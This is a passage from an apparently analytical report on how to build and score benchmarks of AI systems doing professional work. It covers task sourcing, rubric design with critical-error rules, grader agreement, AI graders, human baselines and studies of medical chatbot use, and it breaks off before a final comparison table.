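
### Where tasks come from

Four recent benchmarks found their tasks in different ways.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Main source | Best score at launch | Later best score |
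|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index, October 2025 | 240 | Past freelance projects | 2.5% of projects at least as good as the freelancer's | 41.3% (November 2026) |
| AlphaEval, April 2026 | 94 | Requests from seven companies | Average of 64.41 out of 100 | |
| Agents' Last Exam, June 2026 | 1,490 | Submissions by practitioners | 24.0% of public tasks with full marks | |
| OSWorld 2.0, June 2026 | 108 | Annotators who studied the field | 20.6% of tasks fully completed | 44.3% |

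The scores use different measures, so they don't show which benchmark is hardest.

Mazeika and colleagues bought finished work from freelancers for an average of $41 per sample, though the original projects cost an average of $633 and took a median of 11.5 hours. Most of the projects had a paying client, and all come with a professional's result for comparison. But they included only projects that a freelancer could complete alone from a written brief, and left out kinds of work that require talking to the client, working in a team or waiting to see whether the result succeeds. They also required each brief and its files to contain everything needed, whereas a freelancer may have to find out what the client forgot to mention.

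Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5 in mid-2026. Some of that gain may be due to the software around the model, which the Center, one of the benchmark's creators, had also improved. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent, according to the model's product page, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

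Sun and colleagues asked practitioners to submit their own past projects, which then pass through five gates:

1. An advisory committee helps to recruit specialists in each field.
2. The specialist uploads a project and, with help from AI tools, specifies the description, input files, software, expected result and marking method.
3. Reviewers accept the proposal or return it for revision.
4. Engineers build the task, try it out and go back to the specialist if anything is missing.
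5. An expert committee checks that the reference answer is correct, that the marking is neither too strict nor too lenient, and that the task provides enough information.

These gates should catch many errors, but they favour projects that engineers can rebuild and mark automatically. Most of the institutions the benchmark's contributors list are universities. Academics practise scientific research, but in fields such as manufacturing some specialists may study the work more than they do it.

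For AlphaEval, the researchers spent about a month with each company, with meetings at least weekly and some site visits, then revised the tasks three or four times. Of the four approaches, this is the closest to the interviews and observation that human factors researchers use. It can also produce reference answers that no outsider could write. In one hiring task, the system chooses 6 of 24 applicants for an internship, and the scoring program compares its choices with the company's real interview decisions. No system scored above 38.91 in human resources. The low scores may partly reflect the employer's own preferences, since another good recruiter might choose different people. The partners were mostly companies that already sell products built on AI agents, so their tasks probably suit AI better than most.

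A small group of trained annotators produced about 90 per cent of the tasks in *OSWORLD 2.0*. They learned each field by watching YouTube tutorials, reading official documentation and using the software, and took ideas from Reddit discussions and their own jobs. *OSWORLD 2.0* notes that complete professional workflows are rarely public, and that most public material is introductory tutorials and isolated problems. Annotators who learn from that material are likely to reproduce work as imagined rather than work as practitioners do it.

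The designers also tried three other sources. Interviews with practitioners produced high-quality tasks but were expensive to scale up. Questionnaires yielded few usable tasks, because respondents misjudged how complex a task should be and seldom supplied missing context later. Tasks proposed by an AI model had unrealistic files and combined unrelated operations. The cost of interviews is a bigger obstacle for a benchmark covering seven domains than for a designer who wants 20 tasks from one profession and can get several from each interviewee.

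Later scores on this benchmark are hard to interpret. Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard shows Claude Opus 5 fully completing 44.33 per cent of tasks, with a partial score of 77.67 per cent for checkpoints met. Anthropic gives Claude Fable 5.2 a partial score of 89.3 per cent on a subset of version 2.1. According to Steel.dev, an unofficial tracker, newer releases changed both the tasks and the grading, and the highest full-completion figure it lists is 32.0 per cent. A partial score can also be high when the work is unusable. For example, an expense claim with one wrong amount may pass most of its checkpoints.

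### How automatic marking changes the task

Designers' preference for easily checked tasks also affects how they write each task. Sun and colleagues reject "Design an RPG game with monsters" because no program can check the result objectively. They suggest having the system reproduce a specific existing game, so a program can compare the maps, characters and events. Reproducing a game takes skill, but the system no longer has to decide what makes a game worth playing.

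The same thing can happen to the pharmacist's task as a designer rewrites the request.

| Request | How to mark the answer | What the system no longer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| "She's going home this afternoon. Please sort out her medicines." | A pharmacist reviews all the work | Nothing has been removed |
| "List every difference between these two medication lists." | A program compares the answer with a stored list | Find other records and decide which differences matter |
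| "Was she taking 5 or 10 milligrams of ramipril?" | A program checks one number | Notice that the dose was in doubt |

Each version is easier to mark than the one before but less like the actual job. Lu and colleagues observe that removing all the ambiguity from a request also removes what makes such tasks difficult. Practitioners also leave requirements out of written requests because they consider them obvious, and a system has to know or discover those requirements.

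Some ambiguity is just bad writing. According to Epoch AI, many instructions in the original OSWorld were unclear enough that scores partly measured how well a system interpreted them. The designer should rewrite a request if a practitioner could not work out what it means from the files, by asking someone, or from professional knowledge. To check this, the designer can give the task to two practitioners who did not help write it. If they interpret the request differently and both have good reasons, the marking should accept both interpretations.

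Gupta and Chandwani keep their requests fairly open but require the agent to save intermediate files, such as the sources it cites for each chapter. Graders can check these files even when the finished work has no single right answer. In the pharmacist's task, the agent could record the evidence for each change to the medication list. But requiring a file hints at the step that produces it, so the designer should ask only for records that the job requires.

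### Confidentiality, leakage and selection

Confidentiality keeps some work out of tests. Mazeika and colleagues excluded most legal categories because they involved personal information. The companies in AlphaEval were cautious about sharing their grading criteria, which contained knowledge useful to competitors. Public benchmarks therefore probably include too little of the work that clients most want to keep private.

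An organisation can avoid this problem by testing systems on its own work without publishing the tasks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for its employees.

Published tasks can leak into the data that developers use to train new models. Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of their 240 projects private and block websites that show parts of some answers. Sun and colleagues have released 150 tasks and plan to replace those they retire with tasks from their private set.

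Outsiders can't check private tasks for mistakes. Because the original OSWorld tasks were public, Epoch AI could report serious errors in about 10 per cent of them, a rate it considers similar to that of many benchmarks. *OSWORLD 2.0* makes all 108 of its tasks public, which helps reviewers but increases the risk of leakage. A designer could compromise by publishing a few complete task packages and letting independent practitioners inspect the rest under a confidentiality agreement.

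Designers also tend to keep tasks that current models fail, because a benchmark on which every system scores 95 per cent can't show which is better. If a system succeeds at 80 of 100 typical tasks, and the designer keeps all 20 failures but only 10 of the successes, the score falls from 80 to 33 per cent without any change in the system. Some of the failures will also have been bad luck, so the same system would probably score higher on a second attempt, which could be mistaken for progress.

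Agents' Last Exam sorts its public tasks into three overlapping tiers, and the hardest contains 38 tasks on which most agents never earned full marks. Sun and colleagues say so openly. The tier is useful for tracking the best systems, but it doesn't measure how much of a profession's work AI can do. For the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing and related categories partly because AI could already do many of those projects, but they didn't remove individual projects for that reason. Excluding writing probably makes the score lower than it would be across all freelance work, while excluding client contact and teamwork may make it higher. The 41.3 per cent score therefore can't be read as the share of all freelance work that AI can do.

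### The pharmacist's task as a package

The package below turns the discharge of the woman on ramipril into a test task. A hospital pharmacist and a doctor would need to check the clinical details before anyone used it.

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Start | It is 1 pm. A nurse writes, "Bed 12 is going home at 3. Please sort out her medicines." |
| Files | The family doctor's list, the hospital chart, a week of blood results, the discharge prescriptions and several old letters that have no bearing on the case |
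| Planted conflict | The family doctor's list says 10 milligrams of ramipril. The patient says 5, and the community pharmacy has only ever supplied 5 |
| Missing reason | The chart says that a doctor stopped the ramipril because the patient was "acutely unwell". The high potassium is in the blood results for day two |
| People | The patient, her daughter, the community pharmacy and the hospital doctor. The daughter mentions the pill box only if the system asks who organises the tablets |
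| Late answer | The doctor doesn't reply until after the patient has left, then says to stop the spironolactone as well until she has had another blood test |
| Handover at 3 pm | A list without ramipril that gives the earlier dose as 5 milligrams, explains the likely reason for stopping it, marks the doctor's decision as outstanding and arranges a blood test. The daughter knows to leave ramipril out of the pill box |
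| Handover after the reply | A corrected list for the family doctor and the community pharmacy that clearly replaces the first one, and a call to the daughter about the spironolactone |

The pharmacy's supply history isn't among the files, so the system has to request it. If the designer included it, the system would only have to compare three numbers, whereas the pharmacist first had to realise that a third source was worth consulting.

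An AI system might finish the task in four minutes, so if the doctor's late reply were scheduled for 4 pm by a real clock, it would arrive long after the test had ended. The designer can instead use a simulated clock and send the reply once the first list has gone out and the patient has left.

The package also needs a companion case in which the records agree, the chart gives a clear reason and the doctor answers at once. This would expose a system that calls everyone and delays every patient. The designer can make more versions by closing the pharmacy or changing the potassium result.

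Even this package leaves out a good deal. The simulated patient answers in clear written sentences, while a real one may be hard of hearing or embarrassed about missing doses. A real pharmacist can also see when a patient looks confused, and usually has other discharges to prepare at the same time. The designer could add a second patient to the same afternoon with fairly little work, but reproducing the bedside conversation would require actors or a trial on a ward.

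### Signs that an outsider wrote the task

A reviewer can often recognise a task by someone who doesn't know the work, even without being an expert in the field:

- Every file is relevant, and the files never disagree. A patient has two medicines instead of a dozen or more.
- The request names the difficulty or lists the steps in the order a tutorial would teach them.
- Nobody is available to answer questions, or the only available person knows exactly the missing fact.
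- The task doesn't say who will receive the work or what they need it for.
- The difficulty comes from repetition or from joining unrelated jobs together. In real work, a mistake in an early step usually affects later ones.
- The software is wrong for the trade. Sun and colleagues expect architectural experts to use SolidWorks or Rhino, not AutoCAD, to turn a flat blueprint into a 3D model.
- The marking would accept something useless. A task in which the user wants the shortest walking route fails in this way if the scoring program checks only the places along the route, because a driving route could pass.

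None of these signs is conclusive, since practitioners who write from memory also tidy up their work. To check, the reviewer can give the package to a practitioner who has never seen it and note what they ask for before they start. If they ask for something the package lacks, such as the blood results or the pharmacy's telephone number, the designer has left out part of the job.

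## Scoring work by the standards of the profession

Two practitioners can agree that a task package contains everything they need and still disagree about which answers should pass. In the discharge task, one AI system might produce a neat list that restarts the ramipril, while another produces an untidy list that correctly leaves it out. The untidy list is safer, but it would not score higher under every method.

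### Four ways to judge a piece of work

In a blind pairwise comparison, an expert sees two answers to the same request without knowing who made them, and picks the better one. A grader with a rubric marks one answer at a time. An evaluation designer can also give the work to the person who would receive it in practice, and record whether that person would use it as is or send it back. A program can check facts about the work, such as whether ramipril appears on the list.

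| Method | What it rewards | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise preference | Overall quality, including qualities nobody thought to write down | Whether either answer is good enough to use |
| Expert rubric | Meeting the listed requirements | Faults and good ideas that the rubric's authors did not foresee |
| Acceptance by the next person | Work that fits what happens next | Errors the recipient cannot see or has no time to look for |
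| Automatic checks | Exact facts and results | Clarity, judgement and anything hard to express as a rule |

These methods miss different things, so a designer can combine them. For the discharge list, a program could check the drugs and doses, a pharmacist could look for dangerous errors, and a family doctor could judge whether the changes are easy to find. The family doctor shouldn't be the only judge, because a wrong dose in a tidy letter can look correct. For software, the family doctor's natural counterpart is the maintainer who decides whether a change goes into the project.

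*Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, describes several combinations of scoring methods. The company's test of long office projects uses pass-or-fail criteria for what a grader can verify and pairwise comparisons for depth of analysis and presentation. In another test, programs check the final state of a business's databases for changes nobody asked for. This catches a system that completes the request but deletes a customer's record in the process.

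### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which OpenAI released in September 2025, is a test built on pairwise preference. It covers 44 mainly digital occupations with high total wages, from the nine sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and a professional's finished work. At least three people reviewed every task. The main results cover 220 tasks, five per occupation, and OpenAI has published the requests and files for these.

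Graders from the same occupation received the request, the files and two or more unlabelled answers. They ranked the answers and explained their choices in writing. A grader's first assessment of a task took 109 minutes on average. The researchers ran each model three times per task and had three people grade each result. The grading was not perfectly blind, since some models' answers had recognisable traits and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

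Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the original study, matched or beat the professional in 47.6 per cent of comparisons. Because ties count in the AI system's favour, a system as good as the professionals would score above 50 per cent. If 10 per cent of comparisons were ties, for example, it would score 55 per cent.

An answer that loses a comparison can still be useful. When other experts rated a sample of GPT-5's losing answers, they most often judged the work acceptable but weaker than the professional's. About 29 per cent of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3 per cent that were catastrophic, which covers errors such as wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud. In about 23 per cent of the ratings, the second expert thought GPT-5's answer was better than the professional's.

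Presentation also affected the results. When the researchers instructed GPT-5 to check its work, partly by viewing its pages as images, its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. Its PDF files no longer contained the black squares that had spoiled over half of them. The instructions also covered correctness, so tidier pages may not explain the whole gain.

In a further experiment, the researchers cut the requests to an average of 42 per cent of their original length by removing details such as where to find data in the files, how to approach the problem and what format to use. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Which version is closer to real work is debatable. Graders considered 89 per cent of the requests well specified by the standards of their jobs, but Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that people often have to work out what the task is.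 GDPval also leaves out tasks that depend on talking to other people, on proprietary software or on extensive tacit knowledge.

Scores have since risen. A 2026 conference poster on *GDPval* reports that the top model beat or tied with professionals roughly 74 per cent of the time. For newer models, the main source is Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, which runs the 220 public tasks and has AI models compare the answers. It uses the Elo system from chess, which rates each model by its results against other rated models. In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest rating at 1866, followed by Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856. The margins of error are about 26 points, so there is no clear winner.

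These ratings compare models with one another, on a scale that fixes a DeepSeek model at 1600. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, the June 2026 version set professionals' work at about 1000, and the leading model at the time scored 1818. That would be a very large lead over people, but it is based on the preferences of AI judges, whereas the 74 per cent came from human experts.

A new model can also score higher than its predecessor on one kind of test and lower on another. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra gained about 90 points on the test of office projects, where its rubric and analysis scores rose but its presentation score fell. It lost about 45 points on GDPval-AA. Astra took 24 steps per GDPval task and Sol took 45, so part of the drop may come from doing less work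 per task rather than from the scoring method.

### Critical errors and averages

The designer of a rubric decides in advance how much each fault matters. For *Xpertbench* (2026), a benchmark from ByteDance's Seed research group, AI models drafted the rubrics and experts then developed them into detailed criteria. Most rubrics have 15 to 40 checkpoints, each covering a single requirement that a grader can mark true or false. A checkpoint could be "gives a reason for stopping ramipril" but not "explains the changes well". Experts labelled each checkpoint essential, important or optional and gave it a weight from 1 to 10.

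Even a good rubric can give a dangerous answer a high score. In an invented example, an AI system prepares discharge medication lists for 20 patients, and pharmacists mark each list against 25 equally weighted criteria. The lists meet 460 of the 500 criteria, an average of 92 per cent. Three lists each contain a critical error, such as restarting a drug that had harmed the patient, but no other fault, so they score 96 per cent. The other 17 have about two minor gaps each and average 91 per cent. The dangerous lists therefore score higher on average than the safe ones, and only 17 of the 20 lists, or 85 per cent, are usable.

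Giving critical criteria more weight would narrow the gap but not close it, because an answer with a critical error could still earn most of the marks. It is safer to fail any answer that contains a critical error and to report the share of usable answers beside the average score. The designer should also report the uncertainty. Three critical errors in 20 cases is a rate of 15 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 3 to 38 per cent. Even a system with no critical errors in 20 cases could have a true rate of more than 10 per cent.

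*OfficeTown* (Wei, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark released in October, shows how much this choice affects scores. It simulated 23 organisations in which AI models played the staff, and turned some of the resulting assignments into 406 test tasks. An AI model drafted the criteria, and 71 experts in eight fields reviewed candidate tasks and criteria. The experts made 3,842 recommendations to edit, remove, merge or split criteria, and rated each criterion as critical, major, minor or optional. A critical failure makes the work essentially invalid or unusable, and a major failure substantially affects its outcome or professional usefulness.

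In one finance task, the system must prepare a workbook on three accounting differences that total $1,117.50. One entry contains a difference of $42.50, and the records needed to investigate it are missing. An answer could make the total balance by assuming a cause, and a program that checked only the total would pass that answer. But the task requires the system to leave conclusions open when it has no evidence for them.

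| Model | Average weighted score | Tasks with all required criteria met | Tasks with a critical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.4% | 74.4% | 20.8% |
| Grok-4.7 | 77.2% | 58.4% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 76.1% | 39.4% | 53.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.5% | 50.7% | 41.4% |

The last column leaves out a few tasks that had no valid judgement or no applicable critical criterion. GPT-5.6 Terra has a much higher average score than Claude Opus 5.5. But Claude completed more tasks in full and had fewer critical failures, so an employer who can't use partly finished work would prefer Claude.

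Critical-failure rates depend on how readily people label criteria critical. In OfficeTown, 3,156 of the 4,836 criteria are labelled critical, or about eight per task. If a system met each of eight critical criteria 97 per cent of the time, and its failures were unrelated, it would fail at least one on 22 per cent of tasks. Some of these criteria surely matter more than others. A designer can keep the label meaningful by asking practitioners which faults would make them throw the work away, and requiring them to name the harm each fault would cause.

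### When graders disagree

Even with a good rubric, two experts will sometimes grade the same work differently. The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases where they give the same verdict, but two graders who accept most answers will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa measures agreement after correcting for chance.

Suppose two pharmacists each judge 100 discharge lists (the figures are again invented). Both accept 60 lists and both reject 20. Each also accepts 10 that the other rejects, so each accepts 70 in total and they agree on 80. If they had accepted 70 per cent at random, both would have accepted a list 49 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and both rejected it 9 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3). Chance agreement is therefore 0.58. Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible:

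(0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. These pharmacists achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. They agreed less about bad lists than their overall agreement of 80 per cent, since both rejected only 20 of the 40 lists that at least one of them rejected.

The same raw agreement can produce different kappas. *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended legal tasks, compares an AI grader's verdicts on individual criteria with those of three legal experts. Average agreement was 79.36 per cent, almost the same as in the invented example, but average kappa was higher, at 0.589. This implies chance agreement of about 50 per cent, as happens when graders accept and reject in roughly equal numbers.

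Patwardhan and colleagues found 70.8 per cent agreement between experts on GDPval, counting a tie against a win or loss as half an agreement. They did not correct for chance with kappa, which they considered less applicable to three ordered outcomes. As a rough correction, if there were no ties and each side won half the time, guessing would produce 50 per cent agreement, and the experts would have achieved about 42 per cent of the possible agreement beyond chance. Ties or a clear favourite would raise the chance level and lower that figure.

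Graders sometimes disagree because they get tired, overlook a line or read a criterion carelessly, and averaging several verdicts reduces the effect of these mistakes. But disagreement can also be informative, since graders, like interviewees, may come from workplaces with different practices. One pharmacist might reject a list because it doesn't tell the family doctor when to repeat the blood test, while another accepts it because they assume the hospital will arrange the test. The task should therefore say who arranges it. A doctor who saw the patient and one who reads the record afterwards may also disagree because they have different information.

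Taking a majority vote before looking at the reasons would hide all this, and could discard a critical error that only one of three graders noticed. The designer should have graders write down their reasons separately, then check any alleged critical error against the patient's records. If disagreement remains, the designer can report a range. In the example, both pharmacists accepted 60 per cent of the lists and at least one accepted 80 per cent, which is more informative than an average of 70 per cent.

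### AI models as graders

Expert grading is slow and expensive. GDPval needed nine comparisons per model on each of 220 tasks. At 109 minutes per comparison, that would take about 3,600 hours per model. Many designers therefore use an AI model as the grader, because it can mark thousands of answers quickly and grade them again if the rubric changes.

There is good evidence that AI graders can be useful. The experimental grader for GDPval agreed with experts 65.7 per cent of the time, about 5 percentage points below the experts' agreement with one another. With the same rough correction for chance, the figures are 31 per cent for the AI grader and 42 per cent for the experts, which widens the gap to about 11 points. But crowd workers, a cheap substitute for experts, may be worse than AI graders. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), two AI graders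 agreed with experts more than crowd workers did on the coherence, consistency and relevance of summaries. On fluency, both the AI graders and the crowd workers agreed with the experts less than chance would predict.

Results also depend on what the AI graders are judging. In one comparison in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), they agreed with people on task quality 88 per cent as much as people agreed with one another. On two rubrics that were more subjective, the figures were only 58 and 66 per cent. AI graders are therefore better suited to checking whether a list includes a reason than to judging whether a worried patient would understand it.

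Using several AI graders reduces the influence of any one model's tendencies, but they may all miss the same things. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested a way of clarifying rubrics without human grades. The AI graders then agreed more with one another, but no more with people. A designer who measured only the agreement among AI graders would have thought the grading had improved.

An AI grader may also favour its own family of models. The GDPval grader, which OpenAI built on GPT-5, agreed less with experts when it assessed capable OpenAI models. Artificial Analysis checked one of its three-model panels for this bias and found little. On GDPval, experts agreed most with each other and with the AI grader when assessing the weakest models, whose work is easy to distinguish from a professional's. A grader's agreement with experts on an old model may therefore overstate how well it will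 assess a new one.

Scoring also depends on what the grader can see. The GDPval grader had no internet access and limited ability to interpret sound, and the researchers marked 12 of the 220 tasks as ungradable. In the office-project test, Artificial Analysis gives its rubric graders the submitted work but not the source files it cites, and tells them not to fail an answer because those files are missing, so an invented figure with a convincing citation could pass. In its legal test, a separate check against the source documents removes all credit if it finds a material fabrication.

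An AI grader can agree with professionals on most of the work and still miss every critical error. If a grader accepted all 20 discharge lists in the first example, it would agree with the pharmacists on 17 of them, or 85 per cent, but it would miss every critical error and its kappa would be zero. GPT-5.5 assigns OfficeTown's scores, and Wei and colleagues state that the experts' review of tasks and rubrics doesn't establish that this grader agrees with people. The table above is therefore good evidence that averages and pass rates can rank models differently, but weaker evidence of how often professionals would reject the work.

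An AI model can reasonably grade the plainly checkable criteria while practitioners review everything it flags as critical. Practitioners should also grade a random sample of what the model passes, because otherwise nobody would find the errors there. The designer should repeat this comparison between the model's grades and the practitioners' for each new generation of models.

### The time it takes to check

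Whether a system is worth using also depends on how long someone needs to check its work. Suppose a pharmacist takes 60 minutes to prepare a discharge list and 15 minutes to review an AI system's draft. Half the drafts are usable, and the pharmacist discards the rest and starts again. Each case takes 15 minutes of review plus, half the time, 60 minutes of work:

15 + (0.5 × 60) = 45 minutes

The system saves 15 minutes per case. It breaks even when 25 per cent of its output is usable, because 25 per cent of 60 minutes equals the 15 minutes spent on review. Below that, the pharmacist would be quicker working alone. If reviewing took 40 minutes, the break-even share would rise to 67 per cent.

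Patwardhan and colleagues did this calculation for GDPval. Professionals estimated that they took an average of 404 minutes per task, and GPT-5 was about 90 times as fast. But once the researchers added the time to review GPT-5's output and redo the work when it didn't win, using it was only 1.12 times as fast as working alone. GPT-4o, which won 12.5 per cent of comparisons, would have slowed people down.

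These estimates are too pessimistic about drafts, because they count one as usable only if it beat the professional's version. Many losing drafts were acceptable, and a professional might repair a draft instead of starting again. But the estimates are too optimistic about errors, because they leave out the extra work and harm that catastrophic mistakes cause. In the pharmacist's case, suppose the reviewer misses an error in one discharge in 20 and each error takes five hours to fix. That adds an average of 15 minutes per case, which cancels the whole saving even before counting any harm to patients.

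### What a fair human baseline needs

A result of 85 per cent usable is hard to interpret without knowing how pharmacists would do on the same 20 cases. A human baseline provides that comparison, but an unfair baseline can make almost any system look good.

The people must come from the right specialty. For the discharge task, that means hospital pharmacists who currently prepare discharges, not community pharmacists or lecturers. They need their usual reference works and a record system they know how to use, and they must be able to call the same people the AI system can. If the test runs on unfamiliar software, they need practice first, or the baseline will partly measure how quickly they learn it.

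The pharmacists should also have the same two hours as the AI system, because a 20-minute limit chosen to save money would produce rushed work. They may not check the blood results if they will earn the same fee for a careless list as for a careful one and know that no patient depends on it. Paying them partly for quality and telling them that colleagues will review their work both help to motivate them.

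GDPval's baseline does well on several of these points. Its professionals worked in their own occupations and based the tasks on work they knew. But OpenAI accepted fewer than 10 per cent of applicants and looked for people with a record of recognition and promotion, so the professionals were probably better than typical workers and therefore harder to match.

A designer also has to decide whether the participants may use AI tools. A baseline without AI tools shows whether the system can do the work as well as an unaided person. If the hospital's pharmacists already use AI, the hospital would learn more from a baseline in which they keep their current tools, because the new system would replace that way of working.

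Finally, graders should mark the human work blind, with the same rubric and the same rule for critical errors. Several pharmacists should take part, since one person's results could reflect a good or bad day. If they made a critical error in one of the 20 cases and the AI system in three, the difference would be too small to distinguish from luck, and the designer would need many more cases before calling either safer.

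## Medicine: test scores compared with clinical use

Even a test with a fair human baseline measures only what a system produces. In practice, a patient or clinician also decides what to tell the system and what to do with its answer. Researchers in Britain, Nigeria and Kenya have measured how much these decisions matter. Newer models have replaced the ones they tested, so their results are better evidence of where things go wrong than of how often current systems fail.

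### Members of the public using a chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) reports an online experiment with 1,298 adults in the UK. Participants imagined themselves in one of ten medical situations, such as being a 20-year-old student who suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. They chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had written the situations and agreed on the best course of action for each, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

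The researchers assigned each participant at random to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 answers between August and October 2024, when all three models were a few months old.

Given the full written situation, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the best course of action in 56.3 per cent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in under 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the best action in under 44.2 per cent. The control group did about as well at choosing an action, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using the models, which works out at a little under half of cases.

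| Model | Named a relevant condition, working alone | Mentioned one while chatting with a participant | Chose the best action, working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Command R+ was the worst of the three models at naming conditions on its own and the best in conversation, though its lead in conversation could be due to chance. A health service choosing a model by the first column would have picked Llama 3.

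Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out necessary information, and in 7 of those 16 the participant added symptoms later. Two people described almost the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but the model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Across all the conversations, the models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions, of which 34.0 per cent were correct. The participants' final lists were only slightly more accurate, at 38.7 per cent, so participants were barely able to pick out the correct suggestions.

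The participants were paid £2.25 each to play patients. Someone who is really ill can feel the symptoms and has more reason to keep asking questions, but may also be frightened or confused. The 34.5 per cent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often real patients would succeed. The comparison with the control group is more reliable, because the people in that group were acting too.

### Where the right answers were lost

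Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) reanalysed this experiment in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* to see which differences between the test and real use mattered most. They started with the models' score alone and made the conditions more realistic one step at a time.

| Conditions | Cases with a relevant condition | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor's full description in one message | 95% | |
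| Patients' own wording in one message | 83% | 12 points |
| Patients' own wording in a conversation | 64% | 19 points |
| The person gives the final answer | 34% | 30 points |

The size of each drop depends on the order of the steps. Suppose the researchers had introduced conversation first and kept the doctors' full descriptions. The model would have all the facts from the start, so its score might fall only to 90 per cent (an invented figure). Switching to patients' wording would then lower the score by 26 points instead of 12. The two steps together lower the score by 31 points in either order, but each step's share changes because incomplete messages and long conversations worsen each other's effects.

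The nearly even split between points lost in the conversation (31) and in people's decisions (30) also depends on calculating the loss from decisions last. People's final answers contained a relevant condition about 53 per cent as often as the conversations did (34 ÷ 64). If people had passed on the same share of the models' original 95 per cent, they would have scored about 50 per cent. With decisions calculated first, they account for about 45 of the lost points and the conversation for about 16. Using Bean and colleagues' own counts of conversations that mentioned a relevant condition, 65.7 to 73.2 per cent, would also attribute more of the loss to people's decisions.

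Raman and colleagues acknowledge that the breakdown is approximate and use it to rank problems for further testing. The breakdown is most useful for showing what a better benchmark could fix. A designer can cover the first two drops by collecting patients' real messages and running whole conversations. The last drop requires an experiment with people, because a transcript doesn't show what someone did after reading it.

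### Cheaper substitutes for real users

Bean and colleagues also checked whether two common tests would have predicted their results. The first was MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing examinations. They selected 236 questions about the conditions in their ten situations. The models usually passed, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using them. In several cases a model scored over 80 per cent on the questions about a situation while fewer than 20 per cent of its users got that situation right.

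The second was a simulated patient, in which another AI model played the participant. In 300 simulated conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, far more often than real people did. They also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and situation, either all ten simulated patients chose the best action or none did. Their success at naming conditions was unrelated to that of real participants with the same model and situation, and their choice of action only weakly predicted what real participants chose.

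This means the simulated patient in the discharge task can show whether a system asks about the dose of ramipril, but not how often a real 74-year-old woman would understand the question and answer it correctly.

A model's advice can also change with how a patient writes. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked ten physicians and five models whether patients could look after themselves at home, needed to see a clinician, or needed a test or referral. GPT-4o matched the physicians' majority verdict in 91.7 per cent of decisions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the physicians themselves. When the researchers rewrote the cases in more emotional or colloquial language, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10 percentage points.

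GPT-4o produced the rewrites, so some may have changed the medical meaning. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority verdict stayed the same. Averaged over changes of tone and gender, GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points and another model, Qwen2.5-32B, lost 13. This shows models changing their advice when most physicians saw no reason to. It isn't a fair comparison of physicians and models, because the cases were selected for the physicians' consistency. A designer can add this check to an existing test in a few days, whereas a trial with real users takes longer.

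### Two groups of doctors, the same care plans

Clinicians, like the public, don't always benefit from a model's advice. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI help than without it, and worse than the AI system alone. A trial in Nigeria shows that findings about AI help can also depend on which clinicians judge the results.

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, studied 660 patient visits at two clinics in the city of Kano between January and May 2025. A community health worker with three years' training saw each patient and wrote a care plan. A language model, which the researchers don't name, commented on the plan, and the health worker revised it. A physician at the clinic independently examined and treated the same patient without using either version of the plan. The physician then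 graded both versions without knowing which was which.

After 95 per cent of visits, the health workers said the model had helped them provide better care, and they changed their prescriptions for 54 per cent of patients. But the on-site physicians saw little difference between the original and revised plans. The researchers used 450 patients for the grading, after correcting a software error that had always shown the original plan first. The physicians found something wrong with 64 per cent of the original plans, and the model's help lowered this by only 0.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The revised plans were slightly less likely to leave out a necessary medicine, but included more tests that the physicians thought unhelpful.

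Academic physicians with four years of postgraduate training then reviewed the written records of 59 of these patients. Two of them graded each patient's plans. The table compares their verdicts with those of the on-site physicians on the same patients.

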